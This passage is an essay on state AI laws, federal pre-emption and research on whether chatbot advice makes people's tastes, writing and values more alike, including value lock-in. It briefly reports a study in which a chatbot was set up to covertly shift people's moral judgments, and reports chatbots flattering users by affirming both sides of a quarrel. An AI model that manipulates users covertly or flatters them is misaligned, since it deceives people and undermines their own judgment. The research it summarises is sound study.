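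China has tested policies locally under central direction, on a scale that no American network could match. *Policy Experimentation in China* draws on 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identifies 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions initiated, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. A government that runs trials this way can avoid some of the free-riding that occurs among separate states, and it can require the rest of the country to adopt whatever works.

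China's policy trials often misled the people who ordered them. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) found that local politicians put more effort into the trials than anyone could repeat when the policy went national. An earlier version of the study found that more than 80 per cent of the trials were biased towards more economically developed places. A policy that does well in a prosperous city may do much less for a poor county. The central government did not fully correct for either distortion when it interpreted the results.

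Suppose a training scheme would raise incomes by 2 per cent in an average county. The ministry tries it in a richer county with plenty of employers, where it would raise incomes by 3 per cent. The local party secretary, who hopes for promotion, works hard enough to add another 2 percentage points. The ministry sees a gain of 5 per cent and expects the same for the whole country, but the national gain is only 2 per cent.

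A government could correct much of this by choosing typical places or picking places at random. The British pilots that Cai and Treisman describe did better because officials chose sites that allowed proper comparisons or showed how local conditions affected the results. American states instead volunteer for their own experiments, and their governors have strong reasons to advertise success.

A well-designed central pilot can therefore provide better evidence than a dozen state laws when the question is how to reach a goal the ministry has already chosen. But a ministry is less likely to test a way of life it dislikes. Congress, for example, would probably not have ordered a trial of votes for women in 1869, when Wyoming gave women the vote.

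### Different rules for AI

American states are making different rules for AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law. From 2028, it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state had required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

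The effects of these laws are hard to compare because the same few companies have to obey all three. A developer that has to tell New York about an incident within 72 hours is unlikely to keep a slower procedure for California, and an audit for Illinois will cover models that people use everywhere. This makes it difficult to find out by comparing states whether the shorter deadline produces more useful reports or just more hurried ones, and whether auditors catch things that companies leave out of their published frameworks. The states can learn whether their rules are workable, but will find it much harder to learn whether the rules make AI safer, because no comparable group of developers is free of them. The laws' spread also fits the recent pattern, since Democrats fully controlled all three state governments when they passed them.

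A pilot in Utah is closer to what Brandeis had in mind. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Oversight loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

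The stages limit the harm a bad system could do while nobody knows much about it, but they are less good at finding rare problems. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and after 500 patients without one it could be about 0.6 per cent. That is probably tolerable for acne cream but would not be for heart drugs. The reviews also show how often a physician disagrees with the AI, but not whether its patients do better than patients who see a doctor. Other states could make that comparison because their patients are not in the trial.

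States can also give up on an experiment before anyone learns how it would have worked. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

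### The attempt to override state AI laws

The Justice Department's suit was part of a wider federal effort to pre-empt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. In December 2025 an executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws in this way.

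Congress has that power in many areas, but by early December 2026 it had not used it against state AI laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate the people and companies that deploy or use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases.

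Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over in January. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but leave stricter ones in place. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think a federal standard has become possible but do not expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear.

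The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid that patchwork. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says developers need "clear rules of the road". A company with three reporting deadlines can meet them all by meeting the shortest, but it can't obey two laws that conflict. Even compatible laws add paperwork and legal fees.

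One state's AI law also affects people who had no vote on it. If California's rules change how a company builds a model, they change it for users in Texas too. A lenient state could do more damage, because an unsafe model built there could hurt people anywhere. Neither case fits Brandeis's phrase "without risk to the rest of the country." Gerken and Dawson, in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, defend such spillovers as an essential part of democracy. One of their examples is a Vermont law that required producers to label genetically modified food, even if they had no facilities in the state. Their view is easier to accept for a food label than for a model that could cause serious harm in all fifty states.

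The best argument for leaving the states alone is that nobody yet knows which rules work. New York's deadline has not taken effect, and Illinois won't require its first audit until 2028. A three-year override starting in early 2027 would block the first two years of audits. A national rule passed now would also be an experiment, but there would be no states with different rules to compare it with.

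Trahan's floor would keep more variety than the June draft, but only by allowing stricter rules, so no state could show that a lighter rule was enough. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are "more protective", and it isn't obvious whether a 72-hour deadline without an audit protects people better than a 15-day deadline with one.

Pre-emption is easiest to defend for laws about building AI models, where every state is regulating the same companies, the effects cross borders, and states learn relatively little from comparing results. It is much harder to defend for laws about using AI, which a state can test mainly on its own residents. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, makes roughly this distinction. Under it, Utah could probably continue its acne trial, though Illinois might never hold its first audit.

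## Does AI advice make people's choices more alike?

Many people now take their questions to the same few chatbots. If those chatbots give everyone similar advice and people follow it, their choices could become more alike without any change in the law, much as Mill feared would happen when everyone read the same newspapers. Researchers have tested this mainly on films, prose and ideas, and only occasionally on decisions about how to live.

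### Why a language model tends towards common answers

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. Suppose a hundred people write about how to spend a free week, and 40 of them choose a beach, 10 choose a monastery and the rest choose other things. A model that reproduced these proportions would preserve the variety, suggesting a monastery to one user in ten, while a model that always gave the most likely answer would suggest the beach to everyone. Chatbots usually fall in between, because developers leave some randomness in the choice of words.

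In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School says of AI's most likely answer, "by definition, that's average". More precisely, it is the most common answer rather than the average one, but someone who asks AI for a suggestion without describing themselves will usually get what suits most people.

Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make common answers commoner still. In theory, a standard form of this training multiplies the probability of each answer by

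*e^(r/β)*

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's average rating, and *β* sets how closely the model has to stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the beach gets an average rating of 0.7 and the monastery 0.5, because a few raters love the idea of a monastery and most don't. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of the model suggesting the beach rather than the monastery go from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1. The raters who loved the monastery make little difference, because the training uses the average.

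Training on ratings may also affect the tone of advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) gives it as one plausible reason chatbots tend to validate their users, hedge, and put avoiding harm first. But a user can change which answers are likely by saying more about herself. If she mentions that she is devout and tired of noise, the chatbot becomes much more likely to suggest the monastery.

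### Agents that choose for people

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an AI agent, a system that can choose and act for a user, makes some of a person's choices. It looks at how far the person's choices differ from other people's (distinctiveness) and how varied the person's own choices are (breadth).

Their first study used about 110,000 pages that 1,000 American Facebook users followed. For each user, the researchers took 100 of these pages, sorted them into 50 random pairs, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. They gave a generic agent no information about the user, and gave a personalised agent the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line summary of the user's status updates.

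The baseline was one page drawn at random from each pair. Since the user had chosen both pages, a random draw gives a fair sample of that person's interests, and any consistent difference from it comes from the agent. The agents could also do little damage, because they could pick only pages the user had already chosen.

Matz and her colleagues scored distinctiveness by how few people followed the chosen pages. In their data, 12,353 people followed Eminem and 69 followed Edith Piaf. They measured breadth in two ways. One was how evenly the pages were spread over topics such as music and sport:

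*H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of pages on topic *i*, and *k* is the number of topics. Someone who follows four topics equally scores 1. Someone with 70 per cent of her pages on one topic and 10 per cent on each of the other three scores 0.68. The other measure, psychological breadth, measured how much the personalities of the pages' followers varied from page to page.

In the second study, 348 people browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 items from each, making 12,097 choices. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items from the same catalogues. The personalised agent had a summary of the participant based on their ChatGPT history. This time the researchers measured psychological breadth by how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed in meaning.

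The second study used two baselines, a random draw from the catalogue and the lists participants made themselves. The random draw shows how varied the lists would be if nobody had any tastes. All the lists, including the participants' own, were less distinctive and less varied than the random draw. The participants' own lists are the more useful baseline because they show what people would have chosen without an agent.

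The table gives the differences from the random draw in the Facebook study and from people's own lists in the catalogue study. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of the agent (*d*) | Facebook, generic | Facebook, personalised | Catalogue, generic | Catalogue, personalised |
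|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Breadth of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | no difference |
| Psychological breadth | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Given a full catalogue, the generic agent strongly favoured popular items but chose them from every genre. The personalised agent picked less popular items than the participants had picked for themselves. This may be because people choose titles they recognise, whereas the agent had descriptions of all 150 items. But the picks it made for each participant were more alike than the participant's own.

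If everyone in a town used the generic agent, the residents would have broad but rather similar tastes. With personalised agents they would differ more from one another, but each would see less of what the others liked. Mill would have seen either as a loss, because he wanted people to differ and also to know how others lived. An agent that keeps to its user's known tastes provides few encounters like the visits between pairs in the Montpellier experiment. Even a perfect agent would deprive its user of practice in choosing.

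The measure of distinctiveness has a weakness, because it reflects how popular choices are, not how much they overlap between users. If a personalised agent gave a thousand users the same obscure podcast, all of them would score as distinctive.

The researchers also tried agents that picked one item at a time, which is closer to how someone would use an assistant to book restaurants. The generic agent then lost its advantage in breadth, and its spread over topics fell to about 0.7 standard deviations below that of people's own lists. An agent that knew which items the participant had already picked, and added its own one by one, was almost 1.4 standard deviations below, though this comparison is a little unfair because the agent had to avoid those items. Most of the personalised agents also failed to preserve differences in how adventurous people were, so participants with unusual tastes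 were generally no more likely than others to get an unusual list.

More reassuringly, the same study found that the order in which participants saw the catalogue made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Some saw it in random order, some in an order ChatGPT had chosen for a general audience, and some in an order it had chosen for them personally. These participants could see all the options and made the final choice themselves, so the large effects in the table came from letting AI choose, not from getting its suggestions.

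### Writing and ideas

Chatbots seem to have made writing more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues examined more than 880,000 texts. They scored how complex each text was and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the abstracts, where it was already falling, it began to fall nearly three times as fast. A rise in AI-written text also predicted later falls in variation in the stories and abstracts, but not in the local news, possibly because editors were already enforcing a house style.

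Other things changed after 2022, so Sourati and his colleagues also ran a direct test. They had three language models rewrite 2,000 stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. Rewriting generally made the texts more alike in complexity, with a reported reduction in variance of 21 to 50 per cent. Variance rose in at least one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though chance could explain that increase.

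The rewritten texts also revealed less about who had written them. Software that guessed authors' age, politics or personality from their prose did about 6 points worse out of 100, and its errors leaned towards older, male and politically liberal authors. But the rewriting hardly changed what people had said, so people who disagreed would sound more alike while still expressing different views. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, 87 per cent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 against the originals.

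People can lose more of their own content when AI offers suggestions while they are still deciding what to write. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. This group accepted 12 per cent of the suggestions, but the accepted ones made up about half of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'.

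With AI, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (*d* = 0.44). A program that guessed which country a writer came from was right 90.6 per cent of the time without AI and 83.5 per cent with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' usual style more than Americans' writing moved towards the Indians'. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, gave a description that would fit Christmas equally well: family gatherings, gifts, and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

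The evidence that people changed their stated preferences is much weaker. The AI always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food. Three of the 36 Indians with AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without AI did. If the suggestions had no effect, all three would still have been in the AI group about one time in five. The share who wrote about Christmas, always the first festival suggested, was barely higher with AI (13.9 per cent) than without it (12.5 per cent). Most Indian participants ignored the first suggestion and typed what they liked.

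De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) gives the average effect as *d* = 0.334. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, a similarity score from people using AI will be higher than one from people working without it about 59 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected if AI made no difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when the task limited what counted as a sensible answer than when people could write almost anything, and some signs that the effect may persist after people stop using AI.

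The effect on any one writer is small, and writers who dislike the chatbot style can avoid it on purpose. Some may become more individual as a result. Variation still fell in Sourati's monthly figures for stories and abstracts, which run to November 2024 and include any writers who reacted this way.

### What people learn from a chatbot and from a web search

People can only consider a way of life they have heard of, so the range of what chatbots tell them matters. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They broke the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their diversity score is roughly the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one makes up 70 per cent of the total and the others 10 per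 cent each, the score is about 2.6.

GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621 on average. The top 40 pages of a Google search scored 3,110, which is 18.7 per cent more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but on these averages it is about 16 per cent less varied.

The comparison is about what a whole population comes across when each person asks in their own words, which is what matters for Mill's argument about learning. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic, and one long chatbot answer may well tell a person more than the two pages she would have opened.

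In most of the model families that Wright and his colleagues tested, though, newer models gave more varied answers than older ones. Letting a model draw on web pages also raised the average variety score from about 940 to about 1,600. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since then. But larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and web pages can't add much variety if chatbots have written most of them.

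The models' answers also tended to reflect English-language knowledge more than local knowledge. Wright and his colleagues compared answers on topics from eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The answers covered significantly more of the English version for five countries, and didn't cover significantly more of the local version for any. Some of this is unsurprising because the models answered in English, but an Indian or Brazilian who asks in English will still hear less of what her own country has written about itself.

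Chatbots' moral views are similarly slanted. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a review by Yalda Daryani and her colleagues, who conclude that chatbots often reflect the views of Western, high-income, educated, liberal men. The chatbots tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. An Amish church relies on tradition, authority and community to hold together, and a member who took all her doubts to such a chatbot would rarely hear the case for staying. A liberal adviser may, however, be more tolerant of unusual lives than a village elder.

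### Advice about how to live

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested models on 5,728 dilemmas people posted to Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. One woman, for example, was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o first named the main value behind each option, and human checkers agreed with 92 per cent of a sample of its labels. Then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose between the two options in every dilemma.

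All three models chose options based on care for others and connection least often, and chose options based on exploration and personal growth significantly more often. The study compared values with one another but did not compare the models with people, and a sensible friend might also tell most of these posters to take the new job.

If the pattern carries over into real advice, it would help experiments in living in one way and hurt them in another. Someone who is advised to explore is more likely to leave a customary life. But a commune or a kibbutz needs members who will put up with a bad winter and a smaller income for the sake of the group. An adviser that tells everyone to put growth first could produce plenty of people willing to join such a community but too few willing to stay.

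Other evidence suggests that chatbots don't all push people in the same direction. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that different models often disagreed about everyday dilemmas. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who showed that models tend to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. If a husband and wife each describe a quarrel to a chatbot, it may tell both of them that they are right, which is poor advice but won't make them more alike.

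People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons, so users were paying some attention to the argument.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether such conversations make people's values more alike. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas between personal interests and obligations to others. They did this three times, with a different dilemma each time, and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. In the second round, three quarters of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini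 before writing. The rest read a fixed list of considerations that the researchers had compiled from the same three models. The researchers instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight than the readers did to personal interests such as achievement (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51, depending on the model). This difference had disappeared by the third round, when nobody used AI. Each chatbot gave different people very similar replies (average similarity 0.88 to 0.90), but the researchers found no sign that participants came to rank their values in the same order or to write more similar advice. By the third round, however, the chatbot users differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others.

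This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect, but with 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small one. Everyone in the comparison group had also read AI-written text, and those with the same dilemma had read the same text. If reading it made their advice more alike, the comparison would hide a similar effect of the chatbot conversations. A single chat of at most ten minutes is also weak evidence about the effects of asking the same adviser for years.

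A chatbot can have a much larger effect if somebody sets it up to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. It was able to make their judgments either stricter or more lenient (*d* = 0.74 to 1.58), and the effects were larger two weeks later. Discussions with a control chatbot did not change people's judgments. Participants did not realise that the first chatbot was set up to persuade them, and they found both equally likable.

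### Similar tastes and similar lives

People can have similar tastes or write alike and still live very differently. An Amish builder who lets ChatGPT polish his business emails will probably write more like other builders, but his church still decides whether he may own a car. None of these studies followed people for years to see whether those who relied on AI advice made more similar decisions about where to live, whom to marry or which groups to join.

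Small average effects could matter a great deal, because so few people try unusual ways of life. Suppose that willingness to depart from custom follows a bell curve and that only the most willing 1 per cent do so. If AI advice moved everyone towards custom by 0.3 standard deviations, most people would notice no difference in themselves, but the share trying an unusual way of life would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, a drop of more than half. Even a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would reduce the share by about a quarter.

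That calculation assumes that AI advice affects everyone equally, but the people who start communes may be the least likely to take anyone's advice. Robert Owen, for example, probably wouldn't have given up New Harmony because a chatbot listed the risks. For people who are less sure of themselves, a chatbot may be the first adviser to mention that they could live differently, or the first they dare to ask, as one was for Malki before she left her Hasidic community.

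## Could AI systems stop a society's values from changing?

Companies train new AI models partly on what people write and on which answers people prefer. Many people now use chatbots, so their writing and preferences already reflect what earlier chatbots told them. An influence too small to notice in one conversation could therefore build up from one model to the next. At worst, this could lead to value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change.

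*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this danger from "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output lose the variety of human writing. Companies might prevent model collapse by filtering AI-written text out of their training data. Filtering wouldn't prevent this danger, because the remaining text would still come from people whom AI had influenced. The paper calls the long-run effects on human behaviour "genuinely unknown".

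### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who all consult one AI while trying to estimate some fact, such as how many hours a week a shared kitchen saves a household. Each person keeps making measurements. The errors in these measurements are random, so anyone who averaged enough of their own would get the right answer.

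Each person also tells the AI their overall estimate and how confident they are in it. The AI combines the estimates, giving each person's confidence a weight of *a*. It reports the result to everyone, and each person combines it with their own measurements, giving the AI's confidence a weight of *b*. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it a tenth as much.

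The mistake is that people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it earlier. The AI treats their estimates as independent too, although they partly consist of what it told them. If confidence is counted in measurements, then after a round trip from *n* users to the AI and back, each user has

*confidence = own measurements so far + (n × a × b) × earlier confidence*

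If *n × a × b* is 0.5, a user's confidence settles at about twice the number of measurements they have made, so new measurements still matter. If it is 2, the recycled part doubles with every round trip, while the measurements accumulate only one by one. Repetition soon swamps them and the estimate stops moving. The threshold is

*n × a × b = 1*

With 100 users, two weights of 0.1 put the group exactly at the threshold for lock-in, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Any higher weights are enough to cause it. If both weights are 0.2, each round trip multiplies earlier confidence by four. After five trips, that confidence has grown about a thousandfold, although each user has made only about ten more measurements.

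Qiu and colleagues prove that a group above the threshold never reaches the right answer. When they simulated the model 15 times with the product at 1.1, the group settled on a false value every time. With the product at 0.9, it moved towards the truth.

The group's false belief may be only slightly wrong, though, since a hundred people who pool their first few measurements could settle on an estimate quite close to the truth. The greater loss is that the group no longer responds to evidence. If a village discovered in its tenth year that shared kitchens cause quarrels, people who were already certain would hardly change their estimate.

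### Does the model fit real users?

The threshold seems low for a chatbot with millions of users only if the weights stay the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the weights may shrink, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI averages its users' opinions and expresses no more confidence than a typical user has. Each user's weight is then 1/*n*, so the product is *b* however large the group is, and it stays below 1 as long as people trust the AI less than they trust themselves. Lock-in in this model therefore requires either an AI whose confidence in an opinion rises because more people repeat it, or users who defer heavily to the AI. The proof also covers trust that changes slowly over time, but only if the combined weights stay above the threshold.

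The model also assumes that users never talk to one another. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves and also listen to an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. Even without the AI, the majority's information counts for too much. If the majority is three times the size of the minority and gets more than 90 per cent of the weight in training, the AI makes this worse, and the effect grows as the groups become more segregated. Giving the minority extra weight can overcorrect when the groups mix freely, and can fail when they hardly mix at all.

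The effect of an AI depends a good deal on how quickly it updates, because fast updating feeds current distortions straight back to the people who produced them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that above a certain speed, practically no choice of training weights would improve learning in all the societies they consider, but a range of weights would if the AI updated more slowly. They also find that separate local AIs improve learning on every topic compared with having no AI, if each learns from the people with first-hand knowledge and influences those people most. Replacing the local AIs with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

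Talking to other people may be less of a safeguard if they let AI rewrite their messages. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models an AI that has a fixed bias and never learns from its users. In the model, the effect of that bias on people's opinions still grows as they communicate through the AI.

The model's least suitable assumption is that everyone is estimating the same fact. In the model, the good outcome is for everyone to agree. That makes sense when the question is how many hours a shared kitchen saves, but not when it is whether to live with one, which Mill thought had no single right answer.

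The model is too optimistic in another respect. Its users keep measuring regardless of what they believe, but people mostly stop trying a way of life once they think it is bad, just as the researchers in Zollman's model stopped testing the new treatment. A real group could therefore get stuck on a mistaken belief even without runaway confidence.

### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested how the loop affects opinions expressed in words by simulating 100 people with the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model and given access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents' opinions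 ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9.

The instructions made this outcome likely. The agents were told that the authority was an expert, that they could not call the issue complex and that they had to take an unambiguous stance. They received no new evidence, and all of them were copies of one model. Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which stories revised by groups of AIs lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AIs balanced creativity and variety better.

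Qiu and his colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year. They used AI to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They considered the conversations diverse if two concepts drawn at random usually sat on distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

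Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. One possible reason for the rise is that people were finding more uses for the chatbot. When the analysis included every subject, diversity fell for both models.

The dates when a new version replaced an old one provide stronger evidence. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on such a date suggests that the new version caused it. The trend bent downward at all three replacements in the data. At one of them, however, four of the six measures of diversity showed no significant drop. Among the heaviest users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

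Even a clear bend would not show that the loop exists. A new version might narrow conversations because its answers are shorter or more cautious, rather than because it has learned from earlier users. The measure also records only which subjects people raise, so two users who take opposite sides on abortion count as alike. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could run most easily.

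### Several AIs with different audiences

People use different AIs, and their choice may depend on their politics. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. If each company trains its model on its own users' feedback, the models could diverge and attract still more partisan audiences.

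To test the training step, researchers trained two copies of each model on simulated feedback, 90 per cent of it from Democrats for one copy and 90 per cent from Republicans for the other. The copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties disagree, and their answers differed on 12 to 41 per cent of them, depending on the model. In a smaller test, fully mixing the two groups' feedback reduced the disagreement from 32 per cent to 4. Real audiences are less lopsided, so the results show that feedback can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted those of today's models.

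If Democrats and Republicans use chatbots trained on feedback from their own party, a single worldwide lock-in becomes less likely, but each group and its chatbot might keep reinforcing each other's views. Democrats and Republicans would still disagree, but neither would learn much about the other's reasons. Training the chatbots on feedback from both groups would make them more alike, but people would then share a common adviser, which is what worries Qiu and his colleagues.

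### When a measure decides what counts as success

AI could also hold values in place by pursuing a fixed target. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people adopt a simplified version of their values, usually a number supplied by an institution, without tailoring it to their own circumstances. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up refusing to go to the opera because it involves too little walking.

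Nguyen's best example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking American law schools, the schools pursued different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving poor neighbourhoods, so applicants had to think about which they wanted. Many of these missions did not count towards a school's rank, so a school that stuck to one fell down the list and lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their missions. The administrators may have been responding only to incentives, but many of the students seemed to care about the ranking itself.

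An AI system that steers money or people towards a target could stop an experiment in living. Suppose a regional government uses such a system to allocate its transport budget, with the goal of raising household income. In an ordinary village, households earn 30,000 a year. In an experimental village, people work four days a week and spend the fifth looking after one another's children and parents. Households there earn 24,000 a year, but the care is worth another 10,000 a year to each of them.

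| Per household | Ordinary village | Experimental village |
|---|---|---|
| Income, which the system measures | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Care from neighbours, which it doesn't | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 34,000 |

The system predicts that helping the ordinary village will raise income more, so it moves the bus service there. Some residents of the experimental village lose their jobs in town, others leave, and average income falls to 20,000. Anyone who checks the records will now see a poor village getting poorer and conclude that the experiment failed. Having the system explore a little wouldn't solve this. It might restore the buses for a year to see what happened, but it would still judge the result by income.

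Human officials make this mistake too, but they can visit the village, and different officials will probably make different mistakes. One AI system could apply the same measure everywhere, and it may also pursue the target harder. *The Technology of Liberalism*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, explains why that matters using Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it too hard. Income looks like a sensible target because it usually rises with well-being, but the two stop rising together when something pushes income to an extreme.

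The essay contrasts maximising welfare with giving each person a sphere of freedom that others may not enter. The two have mostly gone together, as in the abolition of slavery, but its author worries that AI will by default do more for welfare than for freedom. The essay doesn't treat freedom as a complete answer, because someone has to enforce the boundaries and making rights impossible to change "is a type of lock-in too".

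People can use a metric without letting it replace their values. Nguyen doesn't object to someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels better, and drops the counter if she doesn't. A government could review its target in the same way. Language models might also make narrow measures less necessary, since officials could use them to analyze what villagers write about their lives, which an income table can't include. But officials everywhere might then rely on the same model to judge what makes a good life, and its standard would be harder to inspect than a formula.

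Value capture can also be hard to notice. A scholar may come to judge her papers by how often others cite them but keep saying that she cares about truth, so a survey of her values would find no change.

### Where AI adds variety

In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues describe AI's effects in evolutionary terms. A culture changes because people come up with different practices (variation), pass them on (transmission) and keep some but not others (selection). The feedback loop works mainly through transmission, and a fixed target works through selection. AI can also be a source of variation, which is a reason to doubt that it must stop change.

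The board game Go is a clear case of an AI system's discoveries leading people to discoveries of their own. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human player would make one time in 10,000. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the match. The players also began to make moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had made.

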